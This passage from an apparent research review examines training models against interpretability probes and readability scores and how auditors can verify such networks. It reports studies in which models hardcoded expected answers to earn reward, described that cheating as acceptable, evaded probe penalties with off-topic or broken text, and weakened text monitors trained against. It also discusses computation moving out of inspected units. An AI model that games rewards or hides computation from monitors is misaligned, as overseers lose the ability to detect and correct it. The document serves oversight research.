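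In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, predicted that regular updates would probably work better but would tend to produce models that are hard to probe at all. The September results support the first half of the prediction but not the second. Fresh linear probes could still distinguish honest from dishonest text with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 in the original model. For harmfulness, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 after training and 0.88 to 0.89 before.

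This is the strongest published evidence that training on probes needn't make a model unreadable, though it has two weaknesses. First, the main test of the fresh probes used labelled text from the same collection that the training probes used. A model can represent the difference between honest and dishonest text in that collection even if probes can't detect its own lies in other situations. Second, the safer models rarely refused harmful requests outright. They often changed the subject or produced broken text, because a probe can penalize a bad response without specifying a good one. The more honest models didn't have this problem.

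*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) had already suggested that probes might stay useful if they were retrained and varied. It also describes an earlier experiment in which training with lie detectors led to either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up.

### Probes can fail without any pressure

A drop in a probe's accuracy after training doesn't prove that training on the probe caused it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review of the experiments, describes this as the neglected lesson of work by Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained models on programming tasks where hardcoding the expected answer was the best way to earn reward. Even when no probe was used in training, the AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to around chance, between 0.38 and 0.66.

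The models also described this kind of cheating as acceptable more often, in 45–65% of answers, up from 10–40%. They may have stopped representing it as deceptive. A new probe trained on examples from the task still detected the cheating perfectly. Adding a probe penalty didn't further weaken the general probes.

Keeping a tool out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will still work afterwards, so these experiments, like tests for relocation, need a control trained without the penalty. Wong and colleagues did find that the probe's scores tended to change more when the monitor made up more of the reward, though the correlation was weak (−0.24). This suggests that the penalty contributed to the change in their experiment.

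Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the probe penalty worked when both it and the penalty on departing from the original model were strong enough. Under those conditions, all four of their models learned to solve the tasks honestly, and did so as often as models with no incentive to cheat.

The July review suggests that experiments disagree in large part because an honest way to earn reward is easy to learn in some and hard in others. A model that doesn't know a fact can easily say so, but a small model can't easily become good at hard programming problems. Nanda makes the same point about gradient descent, which usually takes the easiest route. If good behaviour earns almost as much reward as bad behaviour, even a fragile probe may be enough to make training favour the good behaviour.

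### Discarding a model or training it to pass

An audit has to do better than its alternatives, and the simplest alternative is to throw away any model that fails and train another. A comment on the March post offers a way to compare the two. Suppose a fresh model is sound with probability 0.6, faulty and caught by the audit with probability 0.3, and faulty but missed with probability 0.1. If the developer discards every model that gets caught, the one that finally passes is sound with probability

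$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.1} \approx 0.86.$$

Now suppose the developer trains on the audit until every model passes. Let $q$ be the share of caught models that become sound, while the rest stay faulty but pass the audit. If the other models don't change, the probability that a model is sound is $0.6 + 0.3q$.

| Policy | Sound | Faulty and missed |
|---|---|---|
| Discard models that get caught | 0.86 | 0.14 |
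| Train on the audit, $q = 0.70$ | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Train on the audit, $q = 0.95$ | 0.885 | 0.115 |

Training does better than discarding only if $q$ is above 0.86, the same figure as before, because a developer who discards a caught model replaces it with one that has an 86% chance of being sound. If the audit still catches some models after training and the developer discards those, the comparison depends only on the models that now pass. For training to do better, more than six in every seven of them must have become sound.

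Here, a repair that fixes 70% of faulty models would leave the developer worse off than discarding them, although it looks like a success by most standards. The developer's record would also be misleading, because every model would have passed.

When sound models are rare, a repair doesn't need to work as often to be better than discarding models that fail the audit. If 10% of attempts produce a sound model, 80% produce a faulty model that the audit catches, and 10% produce a faulty model that it misses, then discarding takes five attempts on average to get a model that passes, and that model is sound only half the time. A repair that works 60% of the time would be better. Discarding also loses some of its advantage if every attempt shares the same faults, or if developers adjust their methods after each failure until something passes.

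The March post rejects this framing. A real model has many tendencies and misbehaves only some of the time, rather than being wholly sound or wholly faulty. The post proposes comparing how much bad behaviour a method removes with how much it hides. This describes the effects of training better, but the person deciding whether to release a model still has to accept or reject the whole model.

None of the experiments measured $q$. Measuring it would require finding cases that the tool caught before training and no longer catches, then using an independent measure to count how many are really gone. This would be possible in the programming experiments, because the full set of tests identifies every cheat.

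### Training with one tool and testing with another

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed using interpretability as a test set, reserved for checking models after training. Goodfire acknowledges that using it in training conflicts with this plan. It proposes that developers train with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and save slower, more thorough ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, for the final test. Goodfire describes all such solutions as hypothetical until researchers have tested them extensively.

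A second tool improves both policies in the calculation. If it catches half of the faulty models that the first misses, discarding gives a sound model 92% of the time, and training with $q = 0.70$ gives one about 90% of the time. The threshold for $q$ stays at 0.86 as long as the second tool works equally well under both policies. If training on the first tool also weakens the second, the threshold rises.

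Wong and colleagues observed this kind of shared weakness, though in monitors that examine text. They trained models against one language model that judged whether responses cheated, and that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other language models that had played no part in training became 30% to 34% less accurate on the same responses, even though the judges had different developers.

Tools that examine activations may be more varied. The July review points out that auditors can train new probes on different data or at different layers, whereas every monitor of written reasoning depends on the same text. It recommends keeping some measures that are uncorrelated with anything used in training, but says researchers still need to identify them. Goodfire cautions that the most successful tools so far all share an assumption about how models represent features, so several of them could miss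 a representation that violates it.

### Readable form and bad thoughts

Developers can use an interpretability score in training to reward readable units or to penalize unwanted computation, such as cheating. A readability score targets the form of a computation, and that form often makes no difference to the task loss. A penalty based on a cheating probe is meant to remove the computation altogether, but the computation may be earning reward, in which case training on the task pushes the model to keep it.

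The probe experiments are a harsher test in one respect, because cheating earns reward on the task while messy units, superposition aside, do not. Rewarding clear units may therefore conflict less with the task than penalizing cheating does. In another respect, readability is the harder case, because unit tests can show whether a model cheated but no equally good test shows whether people understand it.

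The training method also affects which results carry over. The selectivity loss and jointly trained concept bottlenecks backpropagated through their scores, as the September experiment did with its probes. That experiment's fixed probes are the closest parallel to a fixed readability score, and their results support the claim that such a score can improve while its target doesn't. They don't show that information moves out of readable units, because the probes always measured directions rather than individual units. The experiment also included no ablations to find where the harmful behaviour was coming from after training.

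Results about units are equally limited in the other direction. Work on concept bottlenecks showed that a unit can match its label and also carry other information that the network uses. A clean-looking unit could therefore hide a bad thought, but this work doesn't measure how often training would lead to that.

Training for readability can also help an auditor. A comment on Byrnes's post describes a system that learns by rewriting its own written instructions while its weights stay fixed. The instructions have to make sense to the model, so for now people can probably read them too. Developers look at the instructions only after training, so the system gets no signal about what they would object to. The same reasoning would apply to readable units if clear units made a network better at its task, but in most of the experiments with image classifiers and language models, networks trained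 to have clearer units performed worse.

### What laboratories do

According to Nanda, the current convention is to accept training on a model's behaviour, discourage training on its written reasoning, and ignore its internals because using them is too much trouble. He sees no fundamental reason to draw the line there. This is one researcher's summary of the field, not a policy that any company has adopted.

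He would be surprised to see leading laboratories train their main models on internals soon, because their training software is complex and failures are expensive. Commenters on his post disagree about how much of an obstacle this is. One estimates that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days at most. Another observes that many reward models are language models with a linear readout on the last layer, so laboratories have in effect trained on probes for years without obvious harm. But such a reward model is usually a separate network, so it is more like Goodfire's frozen copy than a probe on the model being trained.

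Nanda also questions how much auditing ability there is to protect. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector. Anthropic had begun to include interpretability results in its published model assessments, but he regards them as experimental. He thinks it would be a mistake to abandon a promising training method to protect an audit that may never become reliable. A critic replies that companies tend to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, and that they should instead have to show that it doesn't.

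## How can an auditor check a network that was trained to look readable?

Once developers have optimized a readability score, a high score mostly shows that the optimization worked. An auditor still has to find out whether the units' labels predict their behavior, and whether the network performs important computation outside the inspected units. These questions need separate checks, which can fail in different ways.

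### Keeping only the inspected units

To look for computation outside the inspected units, the auditor can keep those units, ablate all the others and measure how much performance survives. Let $L_{\text{none}}$ be the loss with every unit ablated, $L_{\text{kept}}$ the loss with only the inspected units working, and $L_{\text{full}}$ the loss of the whole network. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{kept}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}.$$

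With losses of 6, 3 and 2, coverage is $(6-3)/(6-2) = 75\%$. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a ratio of the same form to grade reconstructions of a layer's activations. A value of 1 means the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original activations, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than setting the layer to zero, and a negative value means it is worse than setting the layer to zero.

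Coverage of 75% doesn't mean that the inspected units account for three quarters of the network's performance. In a language model, a rise in cross-entropy from 2 to 3 lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 14% to 5%. Averages can also hide rare behaviour. Suppose the other units matter for only one input in 1,000, and ablating them raises the loss on that input by 4. The average loss rises by 0.004, so coverage is still 99.9%. An auditor looking for a shortcut should therefore calculate coverage separately for different kinds of input.

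Even with full coverage, features can remain hidden in the inspected units, because the test preserves their faint activations and every direction that involves them. Replacing each unit's activation with the value its label implies would remove those hidden features too.

The auditor also needs to know how well other units would have done. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five language models for the attention heads and MLP layers that mattered most for each of six tasks. The parts they found were important but not specific to their task. Ablating them usually did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition, but ablating the parts found for a different task did about as much damage, with an average difference of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points depending on the search method.

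Individual neurons were more specific but varied from one example to the next. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of neurons for each example, then kept those that appeared for at least half of a task's examples. These recurring neurons typically made up about 4% of the important neurons for any one example. An auditor who inspects a fixed list of neurons could therefore miss most of those that matter for a particular input.

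How strongly a unit activates is also a poor guide to which units to keep. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each channel of a ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the predicted class. Some strongly active channels lowered it. Removing about 2% of a layer's channels, selected by these contributions, made the network much worse at recognizing black widow spiders but barely affected other classes. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognize black widows and little else. Selecting channels by activation alone was less reliable and required removing more of them.

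### Unnatural activations

Ablating a unit can do damage just by giving later layers a value they have never received. If a unit's activation always lies between 9 and 11, setting it to zero removes the information it carries and also gives later layers an unfamiliar input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing.

To reduce spoofing, an auditor can replace a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss. A randomly drawn replacement has an expected loss equal to the average over the constants it might draw, which can't be lower than the loss for the best constant.

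Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as using zero, 33% as much as using its average output, and 18% as much as using its output on a random input. They reason that at least two thirds of the damage the usual methods attribute to such a component comes from spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found that zero ablation required keeping more components to preserve performance.

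This matters when the auditor compares coverage between networks. Training for readability might shift the units' usual activations further from zero. Zero ablation would then do more damage even if no computation had moved. Ablating the uninspected units would raise $L_{\text{kept}}$, which could make coverage look too low.

The ablation method also affects the baseline. If zero ablation gave an $L_{\text{none}}$ of 10 instead of 6 and the other two losses stayed the same, coverage would be 87.5% instead of 75%. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), some studies use zero as the baseline and others use the mean, so their scores aren't directly comparable. An auditor should report all three losses and repeat the test with more than one kind of ablation.

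### Parts that compensate

Ablation can also understate what a component does. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer's effect increased. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found such compensation in several model families when they removed single attention heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

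The amount of compensation varied widely between inputs, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to LayerNorm, which amplifies what remains after a component is removed, as it did in Drori's circuits.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts don't switch on in response to damage. They studied four language models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of those neurons' signal from 1, its ordinary value, through 0 to −1, the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the answer. Most contributions followed a straight line:

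$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Of 81 downstream neurons and directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Suppose a main neuron adds 10 to the score and one of the 52 counterweights has $\text{own} = 0$ and $\gamma = -2$. The counterweight subtracts 2 while the main neuron is active and nothing once the main neuron's signal is removed. Removing the signal therefore lowers the score by 8 instead of 10, even though no backup has started working.

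Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task and chose neurons and directions linked to words about truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

Counterweights can distort the coverage test too. If some uninspected units lower the loss by 1 and others raise it by 1, ablating them all may leave the loss unchanged. Coverage would then be 100%, even though some uninspected units affect the loss. Ablating random subsets of those units, as suggested for Drori's circuits, would help here too.

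### Reading a unit over its whole range

Coverage doesn't show whether anyone understands the units it keeps. To test this, the auditor should sample inputs from every level of a unit's activation, hide the activations and ask people to predict them from the label. The sample should include inputs that fit the label but might not activate the unit. If a unit labelled "dog" responds only to dogs on grass, its top nine images will all show dogs, and the mistake will appear only with photographs of dogs elsewhere, such as indoors.

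Oikarinen and colleagues propose two sanity checks for the metrics used to grade such labels. Both start with a correct label and a list of the inputs it applies to. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the inputs from the list, as if the label were too specific. The extra-labels test doubles the list by adding random inputs, as if the label were too general. A useful metric should give a lower score in both cases.

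Only five of 18 metrics passed. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often a metric's score fell noticeably on real units, and also ran simulations with ideal ones:

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 96% | 99% | Yes |
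| F1 score | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Overlap (intersection over union) | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Share of strongly activating inputs that fit the label (recall) | 99% | 0% | No |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | No |
| Correlation on top and random examples | 88% | 60% | No |

Recall fails because it considers only strongly activating inputs, so the label "animal" gets a perfect score for a unit that responds only to dogs. People who judge a unit by whether its top examples share a theme are in effect using recall, as were the blinded raters of SoLU neurons.

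Many other metrics fail because most units are rarely active. Suppose a unit responds to 100 of 100,000 images, and a label fits those 100 images and 100 others. Half the images that fit the label don't activate the unit, but the label correctly predicts whether the unit responds for 99.9% of all images. Of the 200 images that activate the unit or fit the label, 100 do both, so the overlap is only 50%.

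Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also used units with known functions to check whether metrics scored correct labels higher than wrong ones. Ordinary correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, against 0.67 for recall and 0.66 for correlation on top and random examples. They also recommend grading labels on data that wasn't used to write them.

Even the best metric can miss a weak signal. For the unit that responded to dogs and cars as $10a + 0.1b$, the label "dog" has a correlation of 0.99995 with the activation if dogs and cars are independent and equally common. Checking the whole range of activations is good at exposing labels that are too broad or too narrow, but the auditor still needs an intervention to find out whether later layers use the $0.1b$ term.

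### Searching directions as well as units

Sparse autoencoders can help an auditor find features that run through many units. The list of directions that an autoencoder learns, called a dictionary, is a held-out tool if developers didn't use one to train or choose the network. For each direction it finds, the auditor can calculate

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i d_i^4},$$

where $d_i$ is the direction's weight on unit $i$ and the squared weights add up to 1. The result is 1 if the direction is a single unit and 100 if it runs equally through 100 units. A car feature with a value near 100, in a layer whose units all look like dog detectors, would be a good candidate for ablation.

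Some evidence suggests that dictionaries find more than arbitrary patterns. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on two separately trained one-layer language models. The median feature from one model had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. When they shuffled a model's weights and trained another dictionary, most of the features they could interpret responded to a single token.

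Dictionaries can still miss much of the information in a network's activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment on a model trained on chess game records. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 for identifying facts about the board with single features, while linear probes scored 0.98. The information was in the activations, but the dictionaries didn't capture much of it in single features.

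The usual measure of a dictionary's quality, the share of variance it explains, can hide such gaps. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction often accounts for most of the variance in a language model's middle layers, because a few activations are enormous. A dictionary can reproduce that direction almost perfectly and do much worse on everything else. If the direction's share of the variance is $w$, then approximately

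$$\text{unexplained overall} = (1 - w) \times \text{unexplained elsewhere}.$$

Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, 12% to 33% of the variance outside it was unexplained. That unexplained variance could easily include a faint code. The car signal in $10a + 0.1b$ is such a small share of the unit's variance that a dictionary could explain 99.96% of that variance and still omit the signal.

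The features that seem most important can also be accidents of training. Delisle and Tan ranked features by the damage ablating them caused. In the most affected models, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second dictionary that differed only in its random seed, compared with 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Removing the dominant direction before training the dictionary, and adding it back afterwards, raised the share of top features with a match to between 73% and 99.5%. An auditor should train several dictionaries and give more weight to features that recur.

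### Does the dictionary beat a random one?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested dictionaries on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

They also trained dictionaries on real language models but kept some of their directions or activation patterns random. Ordinary dictionaries scored 0.90 for how well a language model could describe their features, and the partly random ones scored 0.87. On a test of editing facts in the model, ordinary dictionaries scored 0.72 and the partly random ones scored 0.73. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features.

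A network with random weights is another useful control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that dictionaries for such networks can get scores for automatic descriptions similar to those for trained networks. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that, in image models, one common score barely distinguished trained dictionaries from untrained ones or random activations. Scores based on matching features to labelled concepts did distinguish them.

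Other tests are more encouraging. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that dictionaries from trained language models did much better than those from random models on most tests that used labelled concepts. The 2026 review also describes a causal test of whether changing a few dictionary features changes GPT-2's answer. A dictionary with random directions did markedly worse on that test. An auditor should prefer tests like these, because people can find a theme in the top examples of almost any direction.

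An auditor can't rely on the dictionary's coverage ratio alone either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a ratio of 0.997 for a dictionary trained on the full data and 0.995 for one trained on a hundredth of it. According to the paper's title, such good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

### Training matched networks

None of these checks alone can show that readability training caused a problem, since ordinary networks also have mixed units and features spread across many units. To isolate the effect, developers would train matched pairs of networks, like those needed to test for relocation, with the same data order and settings but only one network in each pair trained for readability. They would then test both networks with tools that neither was trained on. Korznikov and colleagues matched their ordinary and partly random dictionaries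 in this way.

These invented results show how the three claims could come apart:

| Measurement | Ordinary network | Trained for readability |
|---|---|---|
| Readability score | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual activations | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coverage by the inspected units | 75% | 60% |
| Extra mistakes on cars after ablating a car direction outside those units | 2 points | 20 points |

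The score doubled, but people were no better at predicting the units, so the score no longer tracked how well people understood them. The lower coverage suggests that computation moved elsewhere, and the damage from ablating the car direction is stronger evidence that it did. If the last two rows had been the same for both networks, the score would still have become misleading, but there would have been no sign that computation had moved.

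People who write labels and predict activations shouldn't know which network they are studying. The developer should decide in advance how to choose which units to inspect, and should compare the networks at equal task performance. If the readability objective makes a network worse at the task, an earlier version of the ordinary network may be a fairer comparison.

Any extra constraint might change a network's features or make a tool less accurate, so an auditor could train a third network with a penalty that is unrelated to readability but reduces accuracy by about as much as the readability penalty does. If coverage falls just as far in this third network, the readability penalty isn't the specific cause.

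One pair of networks is unlikely to be enough. Suppose coverage varies independently between networks with a standard deviation of 10 points. With $n$ pairs, the standard error of the difference between the two group means is $10\sqrt{2/n}$ points. A difference of 15 points is then about one standard error with a single pair and more than three with ten pairs.

Large models are too expensive to train ten times. Developers could run the experiment on smaller models, or train one model partway and then continue training separate copies with and without the readability objective. The second design would miss effects that begin before the split. This matters because pressure on class selectivity affected image classifiers most in the first few passes through the data.

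### What developers would have to disclose

An auditor can't tell from the finished weights which measurements influenced them. The developer would have to disclose every interpretability score used in training or selection, even if it was used only to choose between finished networks. The disclosure would need to include the layers and units each score covered, its strength, and when it applied.

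Luck adds more to the winner's score when there are more candidates, so the developer should report the scores of all candidates, including discarded ones and those from earlier rounds.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows how easily chance can decide such a comparison. Chanin trained four variants of a dictionary with three random seeds each. On many of the standard scores, each seed had a different best variant. Some scores fell as the dictionaries trained for longer. A developer who reported only the best variant from one seed could present a chance result as an improvement.

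The developer should also name the tools it held out and say when it first used them. If engineers run a held-out dictionary, dislike the result and change the training recipe, the dictionary has influenced the next network even though its score never entered the loss. The auditor needs to know how often this happened and which data and labels the held-out tools shared with the tools used in training.

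Disclosure would be more useful if the developer also provided the last version of the network before readability training. The auditor could then compare the two versions, or at least look for features that became harder to find. Training records would help the auditor verify the developer's account, which might otherwise omit informal inspections.

### When the check becomes the target

Keeping a tool out of training protects it only until developers start optimizing its results, and coverage is easy to exploit. With losses of 6, 3 and 2, a network has 75% coverage. If training makes the network so dependent on its units that $L_{\text{none}}$ rises from 6 to 10, coverage rises to 87.5%, even though the inspected units work no better alone. Training could also raise coverage by moving features into faint activations of the inspected units, which would make those units harder to understand.

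The share of variance a dictionary explains has a similar weakness. Suppose a dictionary leaves 33% of the variance unexplained, and training then adds a large signal along one new direction that the dictionary reproduces perfectly. If that direction accounts for 99% of the total variance, the unexplained share falls to 0.33%, even if the dictionary reproduces the other directions no better than before.

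The auditor could make it harder to train a network to pass inspection by choosing units, layers and test inputs at random after the developer has submitted the network, and by using several tools that fail in different ways. But if developers see the results and keep resubmitting until a network passes, they are selecting a network for its ability to pass the audit. The auditor would then need new tests for the final network, because new inputs alone wouldn't correct a weakness in the coverage formula or in the dictionary's measure of success.
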